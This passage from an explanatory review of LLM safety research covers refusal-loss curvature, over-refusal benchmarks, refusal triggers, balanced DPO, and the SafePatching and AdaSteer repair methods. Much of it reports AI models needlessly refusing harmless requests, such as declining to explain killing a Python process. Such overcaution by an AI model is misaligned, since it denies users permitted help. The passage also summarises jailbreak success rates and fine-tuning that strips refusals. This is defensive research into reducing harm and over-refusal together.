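The accounts appear to contradict each other about curvature. Springer and colleagues place refusal in a few sharp directions, and Kim and colleagues found that the loss around Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights was narrower and steeper for harmful prompts than for ordinary ones. But Guo and colleagues found that extra refusal training made the refusal loss flatter, cutting the largest eigenvalues roughly a hundredfold in most layers. They also claim that fine-tuning then sharpens the last layers. That seems to conflict with *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, which reports that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content.

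Some of this conflict arises because the two studies compared different things. Springer and colleagues compared directions within one model, while Guo and colleagues compared the same model before and after alignment. Alignment could flatten a direction and still leave it the sharpest in the model.

Flatness near the starting point also doesn't protect refusal against larger weight changes. In the two-weight example, the true curvature in the direction (3, 1) is 10p(1 − p), so it falls from 2.5 to about 0.1 as the probability of refusing rises from 0.5 to 0.99. But moving the more confident model's weights far enough to bring p back to 0.5 raises the loss by 0.64, about six times what the initial curvature predicts. A model like this would keep refusing through some drift and then lose refusal quickly, much as Qwen3-8B did.

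Researchers could separate gradient conflict from the curvature account by recording the refusal loss every few steps at a constant learning rate. If the first gradient already points partly against refusal, movement in the sensitive directions grows in proportion to the number of steps, and doubling the training should multiply the early increase in refusal loss by 4. If the training path has to bend toward those directions first, the factor should be 16. Attack success rate (ASR) is too coarse for this test because a small change in probability may flip an answer from refusal to compliance.

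Hg can be estimated without computing all of H, by comparing the gradient at the original weights with the gradient after a tiny step along g. Measuring curvature coupling this way looks feasible for the models Springer and colleagues used, which have about 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, although they say that measuring it takes too much computation.

The output-routing account needs to be tested by freezing the last layers during harmless training. If the damage occurs in those layers, freezing them should preserve most refusals, but Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the damage would occur earlier in the network instead. Comparing curvature in models that are equally likely to refuse would show whether the 11.2-fold sharpening is more than a side effect of weaker refusal.

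## Why do aligned models also refuse harmless requests?

A model that refuses to help kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program, may have learned to associate the word "kill" with refusal. Mistakes like this rarely hurt anyone, but they make the model less useful, and a safety patch can easily cause more of them.

### Measuring needless refusals

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, with 25 of each of ten types. Some use an alarming word in a harmless sense ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some are about video games, and some ask for the private details of fictional characters. The researchers also made 200 unsafe counterparts by changing as few words as possible, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will treat both versions alike, and a model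 that answers everything will fail on the unsafe questions.

The researchers judged the answers by hand. They counted an answer that both declined and helped as a partial refusal.

| Model (2023) | Safe questions, full refusal | Safe questions, partial refusal | Unsafe questions, full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
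| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with an explicitly safe setting, such as how to kill someone in Call of Duty. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to *lexical overfitting*, in which the model relies on a crude rule about certain words and ignores the rest of the sentence. They suspect that words like "killing" seldom appeared in harmless examples during safety training, but they couldn't check this because Meta had not published the data.

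Matching each safe question with an unsafe one controls for vocabulary, but a fair comparison between models needs other controls too. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within a set, the task stays the same and only the protein changes, from an ordinary human protein to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. The researchers checked that the riskier requests were not longer and contained no telltale technical terms. They used the same neutral system prompt for every request, sampled five answers to each, and had each model's answers judged by models from other companies. They also included 15 requests that every model should refuse, and three models failed to refuse them.

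In May 2026, the 19 models in this test refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same requests. These rates include refusals of riskier requests, so they don't measure over-refusal. Youden's J is a better summary because it subtracts the share of harmless requests a model refuses from the share of risky ones it refuses. A model that refuses 95% of both therefore has a J of zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting risky requests, which implies that it refused more harmless ones.

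The wording of the system prompt also strongly affected how often some models refused. When Weidener and colleagues tested five models with different wordings, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three.

### How often do current models do it?

Current commercial models have almost solved XSTest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six of them in August 2026 on 7,664 prompts from public tests, including two newer and harder sets of harmless requests, OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject. An answer counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed.

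| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The harder sets concentrate on requests that models tend to refuse wrongly, so an ordinary user will see far fewer refusals than this. On open-ended medical questions in nine languages, *HealMed* (2026) found refusal rates of 0.44% for GPT-4o, 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o refused none of the questions in English and 2% of those in Zulu.

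The table covers only refusals that the model itself wrote. Some providers also run a separate classifier that can stop a request before the model finishes answering, and no change to the model's weights can fix those refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, such a classifier blocked another 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5, almost three times as many as the model refused. In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers for a later model, Fable 5.1, would keep blocking some harmless uses because the company had chosen a wider safety margin.

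Keyword judges make their usual mistakes here too. Across all of Jordan's prompts, including the harmful ones, a keyword judge put the refusal rate at 32.8% for GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Opus 5, while the two judge models put it at 20.9% for GPT-5 mini and 11.5% for Opus 5.

### Refusal triggers

Lexical overfitting explains why an alarming word can cause a refusal, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* extends the idea to words that aren't alarming. In one harmful training example, a user asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Most of this request is harmless, including "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video. But training pairs the whole request with a refusal, without marking which part is harmful. The harmless parts can then become *refusal triggers*, cues that make the model refuse wherever they appear.

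A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose the probability of refusing is σ(−3 + the sum of the weights of the cues present), and the cues are "help me", "video" and "fake". All three weights start at zero. The harmful request contains all three cues, so each training step on it raises their weights equally. When each weight reaches 2, the model refuses the harmful request 95% of the time, but it also refuses "Can you help me create a video?" 73% of the time. Training it to answer unrelated questions doesn't change these weights, but training it to answer the harmless video request can push the first two back toward zero while "fake" rises toward 6. The model then still refuses the harmful request 95% of the time, but refuses the harmless one only 5% of the time.

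To test the idea on real models, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request, then rewrite the result at three increasing distances from the original. They trained a version of Llama-3-8B with most refusals removed on a mix of refusals and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Before this training, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. Afterward, it refused 71.4% of them, 70.6% of the closest rewrites, 64.3% of the next and 45.4% of the most distant.

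The jump from 3.6% to 71.4% is good evidence that refusal spread to harmless requests. The decline in refusals with distance is weaker evidence about the cause, since the distant rewrites are also vaguer and less suspicious. Before this extra training, Llama-2-7B-Chat already refused 22.2% of the cleaned-up requests but only 3.2% of the most distant rewrites.

The researchers also used the model's activations to compare requests with triggers. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals alone and gave it ordinary user requests from the Koala set. For each request, they found the most similar triggers by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of activations point in the same direction. Refused requests were closer to the triggers than answered ones. But the model also refused about 95% of the triggers, so its activations for them probably already contained a signal to refuse,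 which any other refused request would share whatever its content. Repeating the comparison with activations from before the training would show whether similar content predicts refusal.

The proposed remedy is to use the triggers as the harmless half of the training data. The researchers paired 248 trigger-based requests with helpful answers and used them in place of about 22,000 Alpaca examples. These are the results for the stripped version of Llama-3-8B, as measured by a keyword judge:

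| Test | Before training | Refusals + Alpaca | Refusals + triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Grade-school mathematics, refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries, refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| HEx-PHI (330 harmful requests), ASR | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |
| SORRY-Bench (450 harmful requests), ASR | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

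The trigger data prevented most of the damage with about a ninetieth as many examples, though the attack success rate (ASR) was somewhat higher. The paper describes refusals as falling below their original level, but in this table they stayed above it on every test. The model still refused 59% of OR-Bench-Hard, which is a serious problem.

The Alpaca run is also a weak baseline. Its model refused nearly all grade-school mathematics, so it had learned to refuse almost anything, which isn't the normal result of adding general instructions to safety data. The recovery training of 2024 also used general instructions and reduced Llama 2's utility only slightly. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, the Alpaca version refused no mathematics. It still refused 98.5% of OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 57.1% for the version trained with trigger data, so trigger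 data kept its advantage on requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Uneven learning from preference pairs

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, suspect that the problem lies in how DPO uses its pairs of answers. Ordinary DPO gives the chosen and rejected answers equal weight. They worry that a model may already predict one answer much better than the other, and then memorize individual answers instead of learning what makes one preferable.

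They measure this with an estimate of mutual information:

I = H(answer) − H(answer | request)

H is entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, first without the request and then with it. If the request reduces the uncertainty from 2.0 to 1.2, I is 0.8. For harmful requests, I tended to be higher for the safe answer, and for harmless requests it tended to be higher for the rejected one. Balanced DPO gives less weight to whichever answer has the higher I:

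−log σ( β · [ λ_c · log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − λ_r · log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ] )

λ_c = 2 · I_r^1.5 / (I_c^1.5 + I_r^1.5), and λ_r = 2 − λ_c

In ordinary DPO, both λs are 1. If I is 0.4 for a refusal and 0.1 for the harmful reply, λ_c is 0.22 and λ_r is 1.78, so training focuses mostly on making the harmful reply less likely. Another factor keeps the overall strength of each update the same as in ordinary DPO.

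On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, the safety rate of Qwen2-7B-Instruct was 80.5% before training, 84.0% after ordinary DPO and 92.0% after balanced DPO. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rate was only 3.2 points higher with balanced DPO than with ordinary DPO. Mathematics scores barely changed, and training took 1.9 hours instead of 1.5.

The evidence that imbalance causes the overfitting is weak. The researchers split 20,000 training pairs into a more balanced and a less balanced half and ran ordinary DPO on each. Mistral did better when trained on the more balanced half, by 1.3 points on StrongREJECT (about four requests) and 4 points on XSTest (about eight requests).

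More importantly for over-refusal, Zhao and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest. A model that memorizes refusals might well refuse harmless requests too, and balancing might help with that, but we can't tell from their results whether a model separates the two kinds of request better or just refuses more.

### Does more safety training have to raise over-refusal?

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, did measure both. They trained models to write down what the user is trying to achieve before answering. They used 100 disguised harmful requests and at least 500 harmless ones, each paired with a written intention. They never labelled the request as safe or harmful in the intention, because a wrong label could cause a needless refusal.

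Under one kind of automated attack, the attack success rate fell from 88% to 19% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 98% to 40% for GPT-4.1-mini. Both models also refused fewer of the safe XSTest questions than they had originally, though Qwen-2.5-7B did not. Ordinary safety fine-tuning on harmful requests and refusals substantially increased needless refusals, as earlier repair methods often did, and gave less protection, with attack success rates of 98% for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% for GPT-4.1-mini.

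Some of the drop in needless refusals may come from the harmless examples, since a Llama model trained only on those refused even fewer safe questions but gave many more harmful answers. A second experiment makes the harmless examples less likely to explain the whole drop. The researchers trained a base Llama model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, with and without written intentions. The version with intentions was safer and less prone to needless refusals. However, the already aligned Llama lost 4.8 points on a science test and 2.2 on mathematics.

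ShallowDefend also has the model assess the user's intent first, yet it more than doubled refusals on XSTest. This may be because its model must then explicitly decide whether to comply or refuse, the kind of label that Yeo and colleagues avoided, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

If a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones stays fixed, making it refuse more harmful requests also makes it refuse more harmless ones. In 2023, adding a safety prompt to Mistral-7B increased its refusals of both. Newer models can still show this pattern. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

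However, that ability varies between models. In 2023, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without its system prompt each fully refused 97.5% of the unsafe questions in XSTest, but GPT-4 fully refused fewer than half as many safe ones as Llama 2 did. In Jordan's tests, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro both refused 97.4% of the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, and Haiku 4.5 refused 97.8%. On the harmless prompts in FalseReject, Gemini refused 27.1%, GPT-5 mini 36.7% and Haiku 45.2%.

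Most over-refusal therefore seems to come from training, especially from data whose harmless requests don't resemble the harmful ones closely enough. Even the best data probably won't eliminate it, because a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question, and the text alone may not reveal who is asking.

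## Can one patch reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals?

Zhao, Hu and colleagues proposed SafePatching in 2024 to reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals without losing utility. The method uses the same harmful data to make two weight updates for an aligned chat model, one that strengthens refusal and one that weakens it, then adds parts of both to the original weights.

### Two updates from the same data

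The data are 1,385 harmful requests with harmful answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset with 14 categories of harm. To make the safety patch, the researchers trained a copy of the model to make these answers less likely. They used *gradient ascent*, which is ordinary training with the sign reversed:

ordinary training: θ − η∇L

gradient ascent: θ + η∇L

θ is the weights, η is the learning rate, and L is the loss on a harmful answer. For a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 0.2 and an η of 0.1, ordinary training moves the weight to 0.48 and gradient ascent moves it to 0.52.

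*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) introduced gradient ascent on harmful answers. The method needs only examples of what the model should not write, which are often easier to get than good answers, and takes about as much compute as fine-tuning. But it doesn't specify what the model should write instead. In an aligned model, the most likely alternative is often a refusal. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sure" 40% of the time, "I cannot" 50% of the time and something else 10% of the time. If training cuts "Sure" to 1% and the other two grow in proportion, "I cannot" rises to 82.5%.

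The method also has no natural stopping point. Gradient ascent pushes down the logit of a harmful token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The push is 0.6 when p is 0.4 and 0.999 when p is 0.001, so it is strongest when there is almost nothing left to remove. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, found that gradient ascent significantly harmed model performance. They used negative preference optimization (NPO) instead, which has the loss

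−(2/β) · log σ( −β · log(π(harmful)/π_ref(harmful)) )

NPO multiplies the gradient from gradient ascent by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the harmful answer's current probability divided by its starting probability. This factor starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the harmful answer is a hundred times less likely than it was at the start.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues made the second patch by training another copy of the model on the same answers in the ordinary way. The same kind of harmful fine-tuning removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023, but here the loss of refusal is useful. With only this patch, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused none of the safe questions in XSTest but gave harmful answers to 87.7% of AdvBench requests. With only the safety patch, it gave no harmful answers on AdvBench but refused 98.4% of the safe questions.

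Neither of SafePatching's two patches uses harmless requests, so nothing in the training separates needless refusals from justified ones. The trigger data and the written intentions, by contrast, both reduced over-refusal by showing the model harmless requests. Any selectivity SafePatching has must come from how it combines the patches.

### Combining the updates

Simply adding the two patches could cancel much of their effect. From the same starting weights, one step of gradient ascent is the exact opposite of one step of ordinary training, so the two would sum to zero. The real patches would not cancel exactly, because the researchers ran one pass of gradient ascent and three passes of ordinary training at ten times the learning rate, and the gradients change as the weights move.

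SafePatching combines the patches in four steps:

1. *Random retention.* Keep a random selection of the entries in each update and set the rest to zero, so that a share p survives overall. The researchers used a p of 30%.
2. *Importance ranking.* Rank the weights by SNIP score on the harmful data, once for each patch. Take the top 3% for the safety patch and the top 2% for the over-refusal patch.
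3. *Difference set.* Find the weights that are important to one patch and not to the other, and make sure that the patch that needs them keeps its entries there.
4. *Rescaling and addition.* Compute the new weights as θ + (αP_SE + βP_OSM)/p, where P_SE is what remains of the safety patch, P_OSM is what remains of the over-refusal patch, and α and β are their repair strengths.

The main text defines the difference set only as the weights important for safety but not for over-refusal. An appendix maps a separate set for each patch, so the over-refusal patch apparently uses the weights important for over-refusal but not for safety.

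Random retention relies on fine-tuning spreading a change over many small entries. If 1,000 entries of 0.01 each add up to 10, keeping 300 and dividing their sum by 0.3 still gives about 10. With p at 30% for each patch, about half of the original model's weights stay unchanged, which should help preserve utility.

The made-up example below has ten weights, with p at 40%, α at 1 and β at 0.6. Dividing by p multiplies each surviving safety entry by 2.5 and each surviving over-refusal entry by 1.5. Weights 1 and 3 are important for safety, and weights 3 and 6 for over-refusal. Because weight 3 is important for both, the difference sets contain only weight 1 for the safety patch and weight 6 for the over-refusal patch. The random draw adds weights 4, 7 and 9 to the safety set and weights 2, 7 and 10 to the over-refusal set.

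| Weight | Safety update | Over-refusal update | Which entries survive | Final change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.03 | Safety (important) | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.02 | Over-refusal | −0.030 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.06 | Neither | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.01 | Safety | 0.050 |
| 5 | −0.01 | 0.02 | Neither | 0 |
| 6 | 0.02 | −0.04 | Over-refusal (important) | −0.060 |
| 7 | −0.02 | 0.02 | Both | −0.020 |
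| 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Neither | 0 |
| 9 | 0.03 | −0.02 | Safety | 0.075 |
| 10 | −0.01 | 0.02 | Over-refusal | 0.030 |

Simply adding the two patches at the same strengths would have changed weight 6 by 0.02 − 0.6 × 0.04, or −0.004. The safety patch would have cancelled most of the over-refusal patch at the weight where the over-refusal patch matters most. Selection prevents this at weight 6 but not at weight 7, where the random draw kept both patches' entries.

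The example also shows that rescaling enlarges the important entries as a side effect. Dividing by p makes up for the entries removed at random, but the important entries are always kept, so with p at 30% they end up about 3.3 times as large as in the original patches. SafePatching therefore emphasizes the important weights as well as separating them.

### Results on Llama 2

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, SafePatching cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 24.00% to 7.25% on seen harmful requests and from 21.00% to 7.50% on unseen ones. Refusals of safe questions in XSTest fell from 8.00% to 3.33%, and the MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 6.01 to 6.14. SafeDecoding, which makes safety disclaimers more likely as the model writes, reached an ASR of 2.00% but refused 80.80% of the safe questions.

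An earlier version of the paper used somewhat different tests and covered the alternatives more fully. The table shows its results for the same model. OKTest is another set of safe questions that contain alarming words.

| Method | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, OKTest | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.7% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 6.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 44.4% | 34.7% | 3.11 |
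| Gradient ascent + random answers | 2.3% | 23.6% | 13.7% | 4.19 |
| Subtracting a harmful update | 1.5% | 68.0% | 53.7% | 4.73 |
| NPO | 26.7% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 5.79 |
| SafeDecoding | 0% | 80.8% | 59.7% | 5.72 |
| Self-CD | 0% | 22.8% | 41.7% | 3.98 |
| ROSE | 0% | 43.2% | 40.3% | 4.14 |
| SafePatching | 3.3% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 6.16 |

Self-CD and ROSE both compare the model's predictions under two prompts and adjust each token accordingly. Self-CD was designed to reduce over-refusal, but here it nearly tripled refusals on XSTest. SafePatching was the only method in the table that improved on the original model in every column.

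The small rise in the MT-Bench score seems to come from fewer irrelevant objections. One task asked for the names of people, companies and places in a news story about a car factory. The original model's answer began with objections that "Gigafactory" was a trademark and that the question assumed the chief executives were men. The patched model gave only the list, and the judge's score rose from 8 to 10.

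One reason to be cautious about these results is the original model's high ASR, which was 21–24% in the later version of the paper and 31.7% on AdvBench in the earlier one. Other studies that gave Llama-2-7B-Chat plain harmful requests measured 0–1.5%. Errors by the earlier version's judge, a small classifier, can't fully explain the gap, because the paper includes an answer in which the original model does comply. The prompt format may have weakened the model's refusals. If so, part of what SafePatching repaired was a fault that a different format would have avoided.

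The gains on harmless requests are also small in absolute terms, since the improvement on XSTest amounts to about 12 questions. The comparison with gradient ascent isn't quite even, because the researchers let that baseline train for up to 1,000 steps, as in its original paper, whereas one pass through the safety patch's data takes about 44. The safety patch alone scored 5.31 on MT-Bench, compared with 3.11 for the gradient-ascent baseline, so some of the baseline's lost utility probably comes from longer training.

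The published results also leave out the unsafe half of XSTest, which shows whether a model that refuses fewer safe questions has become less careful in general. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) reports this tradeoff for a safety method tested on Dream-7B-Instruct, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. One setting reduced refusals of the safe questions by 35.4 percentage points but raised harmful answers to the unsafe ones from 0% to 6.9%. The low ASRs on other tests suggest that SafePatching didn't cause a large loss of this kind, but AdvBench requests are obviously harmful, and a model can refuse them all and still fail to tell safe requests from unsafe ones when the difference is subtler.

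### Other models and known jailbreaks

The results were weaker on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat. In the earlier version, harmful answers on AdvBench fell from 23.1% to 4.3%, but on BeaverTails, the dataset that supplied the training examples, they fell only from 12.3% to 11.0%. Refusals on XSTest fell from 8.4% to 6.8%, a difference of about four questions. The average score on seven utility tests fell by about one point, mostly because the grade-school mathematics score fell from 36.5% to 32.6%.

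Zhao, Hu and colleagues later tested SafePatching on Llama-3, Gemma and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and report that it again balanced the three goals better than the baselines. However, they tuned α and β for each model. The success on four models is therefore evidence that good settings exist, but a developer can't expect one model's settings to work on another. The researchers lacked the computing resources to test models larger than 13 billion parameters.

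SafePatching was also tested as a repair for a known jailbreak. The two patches were made from 1,381 requests that had already succeeded under ReNeLLM, an attack from 2023, and the patched model was then tested against ReNeLLM on AdvBench. The attack succeeded less often, and the patch avoided most of the side effects of the baselines. This is useful for a company that has just discovered a specific weakness, but it isn't evidence of protection against other attacks, including newer ones.

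### Which parts of the method matter?

The earlier version also compares SafePatching with simpler ways of merging the same two patches. *Task arithmetic* scales each patch and adds both to the model. TIES-Merging drops small changes, and when one patch would raise a weight and the other would lower it, it keeps only one of the two changes. The researchers applied random retention to these methods too, so the comparison mainly tests the selection of weights.

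| Llama-2-7B-Chat with | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Refusals, XSTest | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 31.7% | 8.0% | 6.01 |
| Task arithmetic | 44.4% | 2.0% | 6.19 |
| TIES-Merging | 18.3% | 2.4% | 6.04 |
| Only the weights important to both patches | 32.5% | 6.0% | 5.98 |
| SafePatching without random retention | 3.5% | 11.6% | 5.64 |
| SafePatching | 3.3% | 5.6% | 6.16 |

Task arithmetic made the model less safe here, which would mean that most of the improvement came from the difference set. But in the later version, task arithmetic reached an ASR of 7.50%, almost the same as SafePatching, and the difference set's advantage was mainly in reducing over-refusal. The results most likely changed because the repair strengths were different, since task arithmetic has to trade harmful answers against needless refusals and the strengths determine the balance between them.

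We therefore can't learn much about which method merges better from a single result for each. TIES-Merging refused fewer safe questions than SafePatching but gave more harmful answers, and a somewhat stronger safety patch might have reversed both differences. A fairer test would try many values of α and β for every method and compare over-refusal at the same ASR. If SafePatching still refused fewer safe questions at an ASR of, for example, 5%, we could attribute the improvement to how it selects weights.

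Applying the patches only to weights important to both had little effect, as expected if the updates roughly cancel there. Removing random retention lowered the MT-Bench score by half a point and doubled the refusals on XSTest. Random retention has the clearest benefit of all the steps, and it doesn't depend on any theory of where refusal is located.

The effect of the retention rate p is hard to explain with such theories. When Zhao, Hu and colleagues set the random part to zero, so that only the difference sets remained, the model kept its utility but showed no significant improvement in safety or over-refusal. The important weights, at most 3% of the total, were apparently not enough to produce either improvement. (It is unclear how strongly the researchers applied them in this case, because the formula divides by p, which is zero here.) At high values of p, more entries of the two patches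 overlapped and the conflict returned. The 30% setting is a compromise between these problems, and most of the entries it keeps are selected at random.

The maps of the important weights are more suggestive. The weights important for safety were mainly in the MLP layers around the middle of the model, and those for over-refusal were mainly in the attention layers near the input. The attention result fits the idea that over-refusal comes from focusing too much on an alarming word, and the MLP result agrees with the transfer tests in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. But a high SNIP score for the over-refusal patch means only that a weight matters for producing harmful answers, not that it causes refusals of harmless questions.

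### Repeated patches and cost

A company that patches its model will probably need to do so again. Zhao, Hu and colleagues tested repeated patching by making three patches in a row for Llama-2-7B-Chat, first for drugs and weapons, then for animal abuse, then for misinformation. Each patch used 1,000 examples from its own topic and none from earlier topics. The table gives averages over the three steps.

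| Method | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Refusals, XSTest | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.8% | 8.0% | 6.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.1% | 27.1% | 2.65 |
| Gradient ascent + random answers | 3.8% | 18.5% | 3.95 |
| NPO | 0% | 99.5% | 2.88 |
| SafePatching | 8.4% | 4.3% | 5.99 |

SafePatching performed well over three rounds, but that is few for a model that might need a patch every month. NPO's result is striking because the method had hardly changed the model in the single-patch test. NPO's loss shrinks as harmful answers become less likely, but that doesn't guarantee moderate behavior, and the method evidently needs careful settings too.

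SafePatching takes little compute to train. It uses one pass of gradient ascent and three passes of ordinary training over 1,385 examples, or about 175 steps in total, on four A100 GPUs. Unlike the versions of gradient ascent and NPO in the comparison, it doesn't need general data or a second copy of the model in memory to keep the patched model's ordinary answers close to the original's. However, the search for good values of p, α and β requires additional compute, because each combination needs new tests of all three goals.

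Running the patched model takes no extra computation, because the patch changes only the values of the weights. By comparison, SafeDecoding took 1.03 times as long per token as the original model, ROSE 2.08 times and Self-CD 2.48 times.

### Changing the strength for each request

SafePatching makes the same change to the weights whatever the user asks. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), by the same first author, instead adjusts the strength of the repair to each request. It leaves the weights unchanged and steers the model by changing its activations as it runs. Zhao, Guo and colleagues vary the strength because, they argue, a fixed push toward refusal is too weak for some jailbreaks and too strong for harmless requests.

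AdaSteer measures where a request's activations lie along two directions. The refusal direction is the average activation for harmful requests that the model refuses, minus the average for harmful requests that it answers. The harmfulness direction is the average for harmless requests that it answers, minus the average for harmful requests that it answers. Because the model answers both groups of requests used for the harmfulness direction, that direction should reflect harm and not refusal.

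The strength of the push toward refusal is then

λ = w · position + b

where w and b come from tests of how much steering each request needed. With w at −0.05 and b at 0.1, a jailbreak at position −4 would get a strength of 0.3 and a request at position 2 would get none. A second formula of the same form uses the harmfulness direction to set a push toward compliance. By the paper's formulas, both pushes act along the refusal direction, so in effect AdaSteer takes two measurements of a request and uses them to choose a single number.

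The table shows results under seven kinds of jailbreak and on the harmless questions of XSTest and OKTest.

| Model | ASR, before → after | Harmless questions not fully answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.9% → 8.1% | 5.6% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.6% → 8.3% | 5.0% → 8.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 69.7% → 14.1% | 13.8% → 7.2% |

Two of the three models improved on both counts, and on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, a judge found the steered answers about as good as the originals. Qwen became safer but refused more. The researchers fitted the formulas with a small set of jailbreak examples that did not overlap with the test prompts. This makes the test cleaner than SafePatching's ReNeLLM test, but it still gives little evidence about new kinds of attack.

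ROSE, one of the older baselines, had stopped every harmful answer on AdvBench with Llama-2-7B-Chat. In these tests on the three newer models, its ASR against jailbreaks was 20–55%, and its answers beat the original model's in less than 3% of the AlpacaEval comparisons. AdaSteer was not compared with SafePatching, so it is unknown whether SafePatching's results would have declined as much.

### Training with harmless requests

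More recent methods can achieve both goals without two opposing patches. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained models to draft an answer and check it for safety before replying. The resulting model answered 96.4% of the safe XSTest questions, and 95.0% of harmless requests on average across several sets. STAIR-DPO, a strong competing method, resisted jailbreaks almost as well but answered only 64.0% of the safe XSTest questions. The training method clearly affects how often a model with a given level of safety refuses harmless requests.

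*FalseReject* (2025) introduces training data designed to reduce over-refusal. Training on these data reduced needless refusals without making the models easier to jailbreak. But the comparison models, which were trained on general data, were already easy to jailbreak. Their ASRs were 33.5–91% across the attacks, which left limited room for the test to show a loss of safety. Repeating the test on a model that resists most of the attacks would be more informative.

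A small patch can also work without opposing updates, as with the prefix that Arif and colleagues trained to imitate a safer model. *Patching LLM Like Software*, a preprint of that work, reports a jailbreak test with 100 harmful requests and three attacks. The unpatched model failed on every request under all three attacks, and the patched model had a perfect safety score. The test didn't include harmless requests, and because the results went from total failure to total success, it's hard to tell how the patch would do in less extreme cases.

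Two studies from late 2026 measured both harmful answers and needless refusals on more recent models. One of them, *Safin-1* (2026), compared a rank-8 LoRA patch with a method that stores safety adjustments in a persistent state in the model's memory. Both methods had the same training and were tested on models with 4 and 35 billion parameters. The stored state had the lower average ASR under jailbreaks at both sizes and caused much less over-refusal. On one set of jailbreaks, however, LoRA cut the smaller model's ASR from 3.19% to 0.96%, while the stored state cut it only to 1.60%. The stored state preserved the smaller model's capabilities better, but neither method was consistently ahead on the larger model.

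*TERM* (2026) adjusts activations while the model runs, as AdaSteer does. Of the eight defenses compared, it blocked the most jailbreaks and refused the fewest harmless requests on all three main models. The results show again that harmful answers and needless refusals can be reduced together, which is SafePatching's basic aim, but they don't test whether merging two weight updates, as SafePatching does, is a good way to achieve it.

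## Can refusal be restored by arithmetic on the weights?

SafePatching improves a model before customers get it. When a fine-tuning service later trains the model on a customer's data, the model can learn the customer's task but also start answering harmful requests that it used to refuse. The provider still has the original aligned weights, so it can subtract them from the new weights to see exactly what the training changed. Several methods then try to restore refusal by adding a second update, filtering the customer's update, or overwriting or deleting some of the weights.

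### Do weight updates add up?

The premise is *task arithmetic*, an idea that Ilharco and colleagues published in 2022. If two weight updates start from the same base model, adding both to that model should give it both abilities:

θ_new = θ_base + Δ₁ + Δ₂

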